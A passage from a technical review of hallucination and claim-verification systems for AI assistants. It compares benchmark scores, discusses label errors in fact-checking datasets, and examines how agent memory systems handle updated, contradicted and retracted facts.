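| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 89.6 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 90.3 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 91.6 | 89.2 |
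| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 65.5 | 59.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| HalluGuard-4B | 75.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 89.3 | 84.0 |

Average scores overstate progress since 2024. Adding RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 74.1 to 74.8 with no change to the model. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages just over 78, about three points more than GPT-4 did in 2024.

A larger general-purpose model doesn't clearly do better. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the same 495 claims. Jev scored 73.27 and Astra 73.83, a difference well within the margin of error, and Astra cost 187 times as much. Their errors differed. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, but Jev also accepted more of the supported claims (about 82% against 73%, calculated from the published counts).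 The test may understate Astra's ability, because the prompt told it to leave reasoning out of its reply and it did no internal reasoning on 407 of the claims. A higher reasoning setting added only 0.3 points, but the prompt was the same. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification.

### GauntletScore: several readers and one verdict

GauntletScore records answers from several models and combines them into a verdict. Its developer, Genstrata, ran the test reported here. Hobbs and Hinson are founders and shareholders of Genstrata.

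A fast model first classifies the claim and identifies what needs checking. The system then sends typed questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, to models from different providers. Hobbs and Hinson call these models readers. For the travel assistant's claim about refunds, one question might be "Does the policy allow requests after travel?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "not stated". A ledger stores every answer with its reader, source and strength, so a reviewer can trace the verdict to the answers and passages behind it.

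The scorer starts from even odds that the claim is supported. It multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio for each answer, which expresses how much more probable that answer would be if the claim were supported than if it were not:

final odds = 1 × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each ratio is bounded, which limits how far one answer can move the result. Genstrata keeps its settings secret, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose one reader's answer favours the claim by 999 to 1, and two other answers each count against it by 4 to 1. Without bounds, the final odds are 999/16, or about 62 to 1 in favour. With each answer capped at 4 to 1, they are 4/16, or 4 to 1 against, so one overconfident reader can't outweigh the other two. Evidence with a common origin counts only once, and a claim with several parts holds only if all its parts do.

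The system checks every claim with two fast commercial decision models, Readers A and B. Unless both find the claim supported with high confidence, the system also runs Reader C, a slower general-purpose model, and settles any disagreement by weighted vote. A contradiction counts only when two readers agree on it. The verdict is a level such as "confirmed", "probably true" or "leans true". For the benchmark, only "confirmed" counted as supported, so the system could reject a claim for weak support even if no reader found a contradiction.

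Readers A and B settled 5,911 claims without Reader C, and their verdict was right on 5,837 of them (98.7%). The other four-fifths of the claims still needed Reader C, the slower model, so the savings were limited.

Hobbs and Hinson froze the system before the test, committed to a stopping plan and ran each claim once. They also released every verdict with the scoring script. Outsiders can therefore verify the score but can't rerun the system, because its code, prompts and readers remain secret. The benchmark's labels are public, so any model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training.

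GauntletScore scored 79.51, with a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53. This interval includes nimble-v4-max's score of 79.45, so the test doesn't show which system is better. GauntletScore ranks above nimble-v4-max only because of the AggreFact-CNN dataset, without which it would average 79.8 and nimble-v4-max 80.6. GauntletScore scored high on AggreFact-CNN because it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, while Reader A alone caught 21.

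It got 15 AggreFact-CNN claims right that Reader A got wrong. Eight of these depended on reading a summary one sentence at a time to find a single wrong detail, which suggests that splitting can help with long summaries even if it adds little on average. AI agents did this error analysis, and no human checked it.

Across the datasets, GauntletScore's balanced accuracy ranged from about 60 on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts, to about 91 on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning. Similar scores can result from opposite patterns of error. On FactCheck-GPT, it accepted 73% of supported claims and caught 89% of unsupported ones, for a score of 80.9. On TofuEval-MeetB, a set of meeting summaries, it accepted 88% of supported claims and caught 73% of unsupported ones, for a score of 80.4. Balanced accuracy also fell from 81.0 for sources under 200 words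 to 77.4 for those of 800 words or more.

### What the agreement rule trades

Hobbs and Hinson ran Reader C alone on only 2,992 of the test claims. On these claims, the readers and the full system compare as follows.

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Reader B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
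| Reader C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |

The two fast readers each accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones, so either one used alone would pass about a third of unsupported claims. Their rates on the full test set are almost the same. Reader C catches more unsupported claims but also rejects one supported claim in five.

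GauntletScore accepts 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than Reader C, its strictest reader (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2), but catches 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones (0.6 to 3.5). These differences nearly cancel in balanced accuracy, where GauntletScore's lead of 0.37 points is not statistically significant. With 1,000 claims of each kind, an operator using GauntletScore instead of Reader C would avoid 27 false alarms but let through 20 more unsupported claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common unsupported claims are and how harmful each type of error is.

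A rule that rejects a claim only when two readers both object could have a much larger effect. Suppose each reader wrongly rejects 20% of supported claims and catches 80% of unsupported ones. If their errors were independent, the pair would wrongly reject 4% of supported claims and catch 64% of unsupported ones. Real models share many errors, so both reductions would be smaller. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims that Do Rosario and Atef tested, about three times the 21.6 expected from independent errors. Besides using an agreement rule, GauntletScore can reject a claim for lack of support.

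A simple rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source did little to improve accuracy. It caught just under 0.5% of the unsupported claims in the test (29) and wrongly rejected just under 0.5% of the supported ones (107).

### Errors in the labels

All these rates depend on the human labels being right. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked the labels of 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each item, and at least one disagreed with the label on 40% of the items. Three LLM judges then assessed the dissenting model's reasoning for completeness, coherence and soundness. If all three approved it, the item went to two human annotators.

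Human annotators examined the remaining 344 items. They found that 117 were mislabelled, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was clearly wrong on only 68. Mislabelled items therefore made up 6.7% of the whole collection, and ambiguous items 9.1%. To verify one ambiguous claim, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Other ambiguous claims rounded a figure in the source, such as 1000.3 to 1000. The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so the boundary between an error and an ambiguity is also uncertain.

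Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and compared nine systems again using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, rising from 76.0 to 86.0. MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter model rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second place to fifth, behind three larger models that it had previously outscored. One of them, OpenAI's o1, rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

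The 16% rate of faulty items applies only to the sample Seo and colleagues used, not to the full benchmarks. They had filtered out statements that nobody could verify and balanced the two labels. They also examined only items on which at least one of the four models disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any error that all four shared with the original annotators.

Annotators sometimes mark supported claims as unsupported, and they also miss real errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that the number of labelled errors in an existing dataset rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, after people reviewed possible errors that a language model had found. Before the review, a checker that found one of the missing errors would have lost points for it. On 150 items labelled twice, the annotators agreed 88% of the time.

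### Whether the labels set the ceiling

The best systems score within a point of one another, and they may have reached the limit of the labels, with the remaining errors made by the annotators. Results on ExpertQA, where guessing scores 50, seem to support this. GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the six leading systems scored between 59.0 and 60.6 in November 2026. By contrast, o1 reached a macro F1 of 83.8 on the ExpertQA items cleaned by Seo and colleagues. The two results use different metrics, and the cleaning also removed many hard items, but a gap of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to the checkers alone.

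Label errors also distort a checker's measured accuracy more when one label is rare. Suppose a dataset has 900 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones, and annotators mislabel 5% of each. The claims labelled unsupported then include 95 that are unsupported and 45 that are actually supported. A perfect checker would appear to catch only 95 of these 140, or 68%, and its balanced accuracy would be 84%. With 500 claims of each kind and the same error rate, its balanced accuracy would be 95%.

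AggreFact-CNN is a lopsided dataset of this sort, with 57 unsupported claims out of 558. When Seo and colleagues cleaned a sample of it, the number of unsupported items fell from 47 to 21. If the labels in the full dataset are similarly unreliable, GauntletScore's lead there may partly reflect agreement with doubtful labels. But RAGTruth is even more lopsided, and GauntletScore catches 91% of the unsupported claims in it, so the rarity of unsupported claims doesn't by itself prevent a high score.

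The error that wrong labels add to an evaluation also depends on which items are mislabeled. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that corrupted 15% of the test labels in several ways. Random changes made detectors look worse than they were, because the changes affected easy items that the detectors had judged correctly. Labels taken from dissenting annotators did not have this effect, since people tend to disagree about items that are also hard for detectors.

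The checkers probably still make many errors of their own. A perfect checker would score about 89 on Seo and colleagues' balanced sample if it disagreed with all the wrong labels they found and matched half of the ambiguous ones. Several leading systems score ten points lower than that on LLM-AggreFact, though the full benchmark may well contain more faulty labels than the filtered sample.

Better prompts also raise scores on the same items. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, o1's macro F1 on the LLM-AggreFact part of their sample rose from 77.3 to 84.6 with the original labels and from 85.4 to 90.9 with the cleaned ones. The scores could not have risen so much if the labels had set the limit. Some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' conventions, but the improvement with the cleaned labels suggests that o1 also made fewer real errors.

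Cleaning the data tends to favour the models. People reviewed an item only if a model had disagreed with its label, so every correction moved a label toward some model's answer. Removing the ambiguous items raised scores further.

Relabelling the 66 claims that both Jev and Astra got wrong would test this more directly. These claims make up 13% of that sample, and they could be mislabelled, ambiguous or difficult for both models. If people relabelled them, mixed with claims that the models got right, without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts, the results would show how many of the shared errors are real. On current evidence, faulty labels probably lower the leading checkers' scores by several points and make differences of a point or less meaningless, but they don't account for all the remaining errors.

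### Support, contradiction and finding the source

LLM-AggreFact tests only for support, so it gives the same label to claims that contradict the source and claims that the source never mentions. *MiniCheck* omits a separate class for contradictions because they are rare in the benchmark. A checker that missed most contradictions could therefore still score well. HalluGuard's training data included both kinds of unsupported claim, but the model gives them the same label, and its published scores don't separate them.

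This matters to the travel company if it wants to block contradictions but only log claims that its record doesn't cover. A detection rate of 77% on LLM-AggreFact doesn't mean the checker will catch 77% of replies that contradict the refund policy. The rate could be higher, because a direct conflict is often easier to recognise than a missing detail, or lower, because the benchmark contains few conflicts. The company would need its own labelled examples of both contradictions and uncovered claims.

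The benchmark also supplies the right source text, which a live system must first find. Hobbs and Hinson switched off GauntletScore's retrieval for the test, so its score of 79.51 doesn't reflect search errors. Pavlíček and colleagues found large search errors in their experiment.

When a search returns several passages, *MiniCheck* treats a claim as supported if any one of them supports it, so each added passage increases the chance of accepting an unsupported claim. If a checker wrongly accepted such a claim on 5% of passages, with independent errors, the claim would pass 34% of the time when compared with eight passages. False alarms increase in the same way when a checker keeps the highest contradiction score.

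LLM-AggreFact also rarely requires a checker to combine evidence from separate documents, as the example of Ana and team B does. Seo and colleagues included two benchmarks that require more complex reasoning: Hover, which draws on facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data. On the cleaned items from LLM-AggreFact, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 86.7 and o1 with worked examples scored 90.9. They scored 76.8 and 87.9 on Hover, and 60.0 and 78.5 on CoverBench. A small checker that nearly matches a large one on LLM-AggreFact can therefore be much weaker when it has to read several entries in a record together.

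## Stored facts that change over time

LLM-AggreFact pairs each claim with a fixed source text, but a company's record changes while its assistant is in use. Suppose the travel company's record gives a baggage allowance of 20 kg and a new statement gives 23 kg. One of the figures may be an error, the company may have raised the allowance, or both figures may be right because 23 kg is the allowance in business class. An NLI model receives the same two sentences in each case and returns the same label, so the program needs more data before it changes the record.

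### What an entry has to contain

Several memory systems for AI agents store a fact as a triple of subject, relation and value, such as (economy class, baggage allowance, 20 kg). If each entry also records a source and a validity interval (the period during which the fact holds), a program can often tell why a new figure differs from the stored one. A precise subject separates economy from business class. The source shows whether the new figure came from the pricing department or from a customer who misremembered it, and the interval shows whether the two figures apply at the same time.

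The relation determines whether two values can conflict at all. A single-valued relation, such as the baggage allowance of a travel class, has one value at a time for each subject. A multi-valued relation, such as the languages a person speaks, can have several. Two entries with the same subject, the same single-valued relation and different values contradict each other only if their intervals overlap. If one holds from a₁ until b₁ and the other from a₂ until b₂, they overlap when

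max(a₁, a₂) < min(b₁, b₂)

If the 20 kg allowance runs from 1 January until 1 June and the 23 kg allowance runs from 1 June until 31 December, the first ends when the second begins, so there is no contradiction. If the first entry has no end date, the two overlap from 1 June onwards and contradict each other. Supersession, the replacement of a stored fact because the world or a decision changed, removes the contradiction by giving the old entry an end date.

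Correcting an error requires a different edit. If the allowance was never 20 kg, the old entry was wrong for its whole interval. The difference matters when a customer disputes a baggage fee she paid in April. After an update, "the allowance was 20 kg in April" is still true, but after a correction it is false. A record that overwrites the old value can't support the claim in either case.

The date a change takes effect can also differ from the date someone records it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time. Suppose the new allowance takes effect on 1 June and a clerk enters it on 10 June. On 5 June the assistant tells a customer that the limit is 20 kg, which is wrong but agrees with the record. The operator later needs the value that was true on 5 June to find that reply, and the value on record that day to explain why the check passed it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval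 Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a system that gives each entry a start, an end and a link to its successor, and retires old entries instead of deleting them. Yadav does not test it on questions about past dates.

### Automatic replacement

*NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) uses a language model to extract facts and fixed rules to update the stored ones. A small model such as gpt-4.1-mini extracts up to ten triples from each turn of a conversation and gives each one a confidence score. The rules, which run in the expert-system tool CLIPS, discard triples with a confidence below 0.3 and look for stored facts with the same subject and relation. If the relation is single-valued and the value differs, they retract the old fact and store the new one. If the relation is multi-valued, they keep both.

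In one of the paper's examples, the record lists a user as working at Meta and living in Menlo Park. The user then mentions a new job at Google in Mountain View and says they know the programming languages Python and Go. The rules replace Meta with Google and Menlo Park with Mountain View, and they store both languages because "speaks language" is multi-valued. But the user gave Mountain View only as the location of the job, and the two cities are close enough for a daily commute. The extractor inferred the move with a confidence of 0.85, far above the cutoff. Sultan and colleagues present the change of city as correct belief revision.

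NeuSymMS compares the spelling of two values to decide whether they name the same thing, with a similarity threshold of 0.85. This is reasonable for company names, where a small difference is often a typing error, but risky for dates and amounts. "3 March 2026" and "5 March 2026" differ in one character out of twelve, which gives a similarity of 0.92 by the usual formula. A program that applied the threshold to dispatch dates would treat the new date as a repetition of the old one.

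Typing a relation wrongly as single-valued or multi-valued can cause the checker to miss errors. If the travel company types "food allergy" as single-valued and a passenger reports a peanut allergy and later a shellfish allergy, the second entry replaces the first. The checker then has no entry that contradicts a reply recommending a meal with peanuts. If the company types "baggage allowance" as multi-valued, 20 kg and 23 kg both stay current, and a checker that accepts support from any entry will pass either figure.

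Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) encountered an error of the second kind in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* when they tested MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. MemClaw checks for contradictions only in relations it treats as single-valued, and an early version of the test used "deployment region", which was not one of them. The detector skipped these facts without warning. It worked once they switched to relations such as "region" and "runs on".

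The NeuSymMS rules also can't take into account who made a statement, because the facts they receive contain only a subject, relation, value, confidence and scope, although the database keeps the source text. The extractor can process the agent's replies as well as the user's messages. If an operator used the same design for company policy, the agent's false statement about late refunds could replace the correct policy, and the statement would then pass the next check because it matched the record. Sultan and colleagues leave measuring how well the system works to later research.

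### Asking before replacing

When a new entry appears to contradict a stored one of the same category, for example a project deadline of 1 May after one of 15 April, *Memanto* (Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues, 2026) prompts the agent to choose what to do. The agent can supersede the old entry, retain it and drop the new one, or annotate, which keeps both and marks the conflict for a person. Memanto keeps superseded entries, and it can return only current entries or the record as it stood on an earlier date.

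This is safer than automatic replacement if the agent has evidence beyond the two sentences, such as an email announcing the new deadline. An agent without such evidence has to guess or annotate. Annotation preserves the facts but postpones the decision, and until someone decides, a checker can find support for both deadlines.

Memanto also has to detect the conflict first, which it does by measuring how similar the entries are in meaning. Yadav found that a similarity score doesn't reliably distinguish a contradiction from a repetition. In 98 labelled pairs of facts, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812 and duplicates 0.800. A contradiction can change less of a sentence than a paraphrase does, as when port 8000 becomes port 8080. When Yadav used similarity to separate duplicates from all other pairs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.59, little better than guessing, and precision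 never exceeded 67%. The test used one embedding model, nomic-embed-text, while Memanto has its own similarity measure, so the result is a reason to test Memanto's detector but doesn't prove that it fails.

With Gemini 3 writing the answers, Memanto scored 89.8% on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, and 93.6% on its questions about updated facts. These scores don't show how much conflict resolution contributes, because none of the five configurations that Abtahi and colleagues compare switches it off. The configurations differ in how much text they retrieve, in the prompts and in the model.

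### Experiments with stated conflicts

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* describes MOSAIC, a graph-based system. When MOSAIC detects a conflict between a new entry and a stored one, it updates the stored entry if the new evidence is more authoritative, rejects the new entry if the old evidence is stronger, or flags both for a person. The table breaks down its results on the 50 errors planted in hypertension guidelines, one of which changed the target blood pressure from below 130/80 to below 160/100.

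| Type of error | Errors | Detected by MOSAIC | Most detected by any of six other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses, thresholds or ranges | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped or contradictory indications | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Conditional rules that conflict | 23 | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 33 | 7 |

MOSAIC found 25 of the 39 explicit errors, which directly contradicted a stated guideline, and 8 of the 11 implicit ones, which took several steps of reasoning to discover. The paper suggests that MOSAIC missed some explicit conflicts because the two entries were too far apart for the nearest-neighbour search. It also credits the graph with making MOSAIC better at finding implicit errors, but the evidence is weak, because with one fewer detection the rate for implicit errors would have been 7 of 11, or 64%, the same as for explicit ones.

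The comparison with the other systems is also uneven because MOSAIC ran on qwen3.5-plus, a model from 2026, while the other six ran on the older GPT-4o. Part of the difference may come from the models. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a system that flagged every entry would have scored 50 out of 50. A system can also detect a conflict without resolving it correctly. On the medium-length version of HaluMem, a benchmark that includes memory updates, MOSAIC made the correct update in 55.8% of cases and omitted it in 41.4%. On the long version, it made the correct update in 83.3%.

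Margalit and colleagues tested the next step, replacing the old value with the new one. They generated 100 facts, such as the region where a billing service runs, and sent MemClaw two conflicting values for each, once with a short delay between them and once at the same moment. This made 200 pairs of writes. MemClaw accepted both values in 90 pairs, and in all 90 the newer value replaced the older, usually within about six seconds. The writes contained ready-made triples, so the result does not depend on a language model's ability to extract them.

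Over all 200 pairs, however, MemClaw recorded a replacement in only 98. A filter that removes near-duplicates had rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the contradiction detector ran. "X is A" and "X is B" are almost the same text, so the filter tends to reject the updates that the detector is meant to handle. Some of the rejected writes were real duplicates, because the test generator varied its wording too little, and the researchers could not separate the two causes. They propose comparing triples before filtering duplicates, or making the filter more lenient for writes that contain a triple.

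Yadav tested how replacing outdated facts affects an assistant's answers. Each of the 90 test cases has two sentences that differ in only one value, such as a session timeout of 1,800 seconds and then 3,600, followed by a question about the current value. Neither sentence contains a word like "old" or "new". One system, MemStrata, extracts a triple of subject, relation and value from each sentence and retires the earlier value when the subject and relation match. The comparison system retrieves the most similar sentences and gives them all to the answering model. Both used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. In a second run, Yadav required both systems to answer every question.

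| What changed | Cases | Correct, plain retrieval | Correct, MemStrata | Outdated when forced to answer, plain retrieval | Outdated when forced to answer, MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, mostly function names | 30 | 43% | 100% | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 20 | 25% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions | 20 | 20% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 20 | 40% | 95% | 35% | 0% |

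When MemStrata no longer replaced outdated facts but was otherwise almost unchanged, its average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%, so replacement clearly caused the gain. Yadav, who develops MemStrata commercially, concludes that plain retrieval cannot avoid outdated answers "by construction". The experiment doesn't establish that, because only the order in which the sentences arrived showed which was current, and the plain-retrieval system did not pass that order to the model. A fairer test would have the plain-retrieval system print the date beside each retrieved sentence.

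The gain also depends on how reliably the system extracts facts from text. MemStrata's extractor produced matching triples for about 97% of the pairs about code but only 44% of the pairs in free prose. On the free prose, MemStrata answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for retrieval with a language model reranking the results. Yadav left that benchmark out of the main results as a flawed measure of supersession, but it still suggests that MemStrata may work poorly for a company whose updates arrive in emails and chat messages.

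### Changes that nobody states

People often reveal that a fact has changed without mentioning the old one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, each with an old and a new statement placed in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. In half of them, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the new statement affects the old one indirectly, as when a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg.

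Three questions follow each scenario. For the cyclist, the state question asks whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The premise question asks for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and a good answer should challenge that assumption. The planning question asks for a commute plan for the week without mentioning the bicycle or the injury. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite graded the answers, and its grades agreed with human grades 95.8% of the time. Each cell below gives the score for same-attribute changes, then the score for indirect changes.

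| System | State | Premise | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

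The premise question was by far the hardest for the models without a memory system. Gemini-3.1-pro recognised 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly, but in 70% of those scenarios it failed to reject a request that assumed the old fact. Newer models may do better, but the gap matters for any runtime check because customers' questions often rely on outdated assumptions.

On the state and premise questions, the memory system LightMem retrieved the new statement in 77.5% of cases. The failure began when it stored that statement. In 60.5% of cases, the old statement was among the three entries it recalled for comparison, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Both statements therefore stayed in the record with equal status, and on the state and premise questions the old one ranked first more than 80% of the time.

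CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own system, decides whether stored entries still hold when a new statement arrives. A language model labels each affected entry as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown, and the system blocks outdated entries from being used as current facts. The "unknown" label suits the cyclist, since the broken leg rules out the bicycle for now but doesn't show how the user will travel instead. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, but its planning score stayed well below Gemini-3.1-pro's.

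Every scenario contains a change that the benchmark treats as real, so the scores don't show how often a system marks a fact as outdated when it is still true. This risk is considerable when the evidence is indirect. In one of the paper's examples, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. A system trained to draw such conclusions would probably also record the Google employee as living in Mountain View.

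### False updates and outdated facts

A system can leave a wrong value marked as current by replacing facts too readily, which lets in false updates, or not readily enough, which keeps outdated facts. The checker then passes replies that repeat the wrong value and flags correct ones. If the assistant answers from the same record, most of its replies will repeat the error, so the alarm rate may stay low.

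A false update has a date and a source, so an operator who kept the old entry can find the write and reverse it. An outdated fact has no faulty write to find, because the error is a missing update. The main evidence against it is repeated alarms from claims that give the same new value. If customers keep pasting an airline notice that lists 23 kg, someone should check the stored 20 kg entry. Forty replies from one assistant giving 23 kg are weaker evidence, because they may all repeat a single mistake.

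How readily to replace a fact depends on the likely source of the conflict and the harm from each fault. Let p be the probability that a conflicting statement reports a real change, F the harm from a false update and S the harm from keeping an outdated fact. Accepting the statement has an expected harm of (1 − p)·F, and rejecting it has an expected harm of p·S. Accepting is therefore better when

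p > F / (F + S)

If a false refund rule would do four times as much harm as an outdated one, the company should accept a new rule only when the probability that it is correct exceeds 0.8. A customer who reports her own new phone number is almost certainly right, so it is sensible to replace the old number automatically. But neither her statements about the refund policy nor the assistant's should change the recorded policy. If the assistant's replies could replace the entries they contradict, the check would treat every contradiction as an update and never raise an alarm.

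The experiments provide little evidence about p because none of them mixes real updates with false ones and reports both kinds of mistake. Yadav's conflicts and those of Margalit and colleagues were all updates in which the newer value was meant to replace the older one, so a rule that always trusts the latest statement would do very well on both tests. MOSAIC's planted conflicts were all errors, and the same rule would store such an error as the current guideline if it arrived after the correct one. An operator can estimate p for each relation and source by having people review a sample of past conflicts.

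Correctly replacing a stored value can still leave errors in the record. When the allowance rises to 23 kg, the record may still contain a validated answer that a customer must pay extra for a 22 kg bag. That answer has a different subject and relation from the allowance, so the rules for replacing a value won't retire it.

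## Conclusions that rest on withdrawn facts

The old answer about the 22 kg bag contradicts the new allowance once someone applies the baggage rules, but an answer can also lose its support without contradicting anything. Suppose the travel company's record says that the last airport coach leaves at 21:00, and the assistant has told a customer that a flight landing at 19:30 will get her there in time to catch it. The coach operator then withdraws its timetable and publishes no new one. The answer may still be true, and nothing in the record contradicts it, but the company no longer has a reason to give it. If the answer has entered the record, a checker that compares sentences will find support for it there when the assistant repeats it.

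Withdrawing a stored fact is called retraction, whether or not a new value replaces it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured how often an agent acts on conclusions that a retraction has undermined. In one of their simulated histories, an agent verifies a software library, the model it uses and the key that signs the model, and all three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice revoking the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library, and the agent's memory returns the record that the library passed but nothing about the key. Every record was true when the agent stored it. When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the objects that no longer passed because something they depended on had failed. The rate was 55% for objects one link away from the failure and 71% for those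 three or more links away.

The usual remedy is to store the reasons for a conclusion along with the conclusion. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system did this for formal beliefs. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that the system marked each belief IN or OUT, kept its justifications, and retracted it automatically when its supporting assumptions no longer held. Doyle's system received explicit justifications, whereas a program working with a conversation has to extract them from what people and models write.

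### The dependency map

In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier at the University of Liverpool that applies this idea to conversations with language models, using the conversation itself as the record. A language model, called the Interpreter, turns each utterance into one or more of eight operations. A symbolic engine, ordinary code that follows fixed rules, then updates a dependency map. For each claim, the map lists who asserted it, the claims that support it, any attacks on it, and a status label.

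| Operation | What the speaker does | Change to the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reports a fact | Adds an active claim with no supports |
| Hypothesize | Proposes an explanation or a plan | Adds an active claim with links to its supports |
| Support | Gives evidence for a claim | Links the claim to the evidence |
| Undermine | Gives evidence against a claim | Adds an attack and lowers an active claim to weakened |
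| Revise | Retracts or contradicts a claim | Labels the claim abandoned |
| Expand awareness | Raises a possibility nobody had considered | Adds it to the topics under discussion |
| Resolve | Settles a question | Labels the claim resolved, if it stands and nothing attacks it |
| Question | Asks something | Adds an open question but no claim |

A claim stands if its label is active or resolved. Weakened and abandoned claims stay in the map as history, and no operation makes them stand again. If a speaker reasserts one, the engine adds a new claim with its own supports.

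To check an output, the program starts from the recorded claim that the output makes. It follows the links to that claim's supports, then to their supports, and so on until no new claims appear. The starting claim and everything reached in this way form its dependency closure. If Dep(c) is the set of direct supports of claim c, Dep\*(c) is the closure, and S is the set of claims that stand, then

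c is grounded if and only if Dep\*(c) ⊆ S

If any claim that an output depends on, directly or indirectly, has been weakened or abandoned, the output is ungrounded, and the system flags it for another attempt, a retraction or human review.

The same links, followed backwards, show what a retraction affects. The claims that rest directly on a withdrawn claim b are

Affected(b) = {a : b ∈ Dep(a)}

The full affected set, Affected\*(b), also includes the claims that rest on those claims, and so on. The query returns these claims without changing their labels.

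### A decision with three assumptions

He and his colleagues wrote a conversation in which a team chooses software for editing documents together in real time. Alice, the product lead, decides on a library called Yjs, run through a central server. Her decision rests on three assumptions: documents are short (a₁), people edit them in bursts of a few days (a₂), and nobody has confirmed a plan to support projects edited for months (a₃). Bob, an engineer, objects that the library's stored data could grow to 10 to 50 times the size of the text, and the map records his dissent.

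Call the decision d, the proposal to use Yjs with a server p, and Bob's judgement that this design suits the present documents e. The relevant links are

Dep(d) = {p, a₁, a₂, a₃}, Dep(e) = {a₁, a₂}, and Dep(p) contains e and three other pieces of evidence.

A week later, the company confirms the long-running projects, so a₃ fails. Affected\*(a₃) contains only d. If an assistant now tells a new colleague to build on Yjs because the team has settled the matter, the check follows the link from d to a₃ and returns "ungrounded". The proposal p is still grounded because its supports don't include a₃. The team's earlier reasons for not writing the software from scratch also still hold because they depend on a six-week deadline that hasn't changed.

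If a₁ had failed instead, the one-step query would have returned only d and e. The full query would also have returned p, which rests on a₁ only through e.

Nothing in the conversation contradicts the decision, even after a₃ fails. Yjs may still be the best choice, and the alarm means only that someone should reconsider the decision.

### What the proofs cover

He and colleagues prove that, once a program has matched an output to a recorded claim, the check accepts the output exactly when every claim in the closure stands. They also prove that Affected\*(b) contains exactly the claims with a recorded chain of links to b. Both queries take time at most proportional to the number of claims plus the number of links, even if some links form loops, and neither calls a language model. On maps of up to 2,000 turns, a retraction query took less than half a microsecond.

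The proofs take the map as given. If the Interpreter had not linked Alice's decision to a₃, the check would have accepted the decision after a₃ failed, and the theorem would still hold. The time limit covers only the queries, not building the map, which used 96,600 language-model tokens for a stream of about 6,000 tokens.

The check also assumes that each output is matched to the right claim. When a₃ fails, "the team should build on Yjs" needs to be reconsidered, but "the team chose Yjs last week" is still true. A program that matches both sentences to d will flag both.

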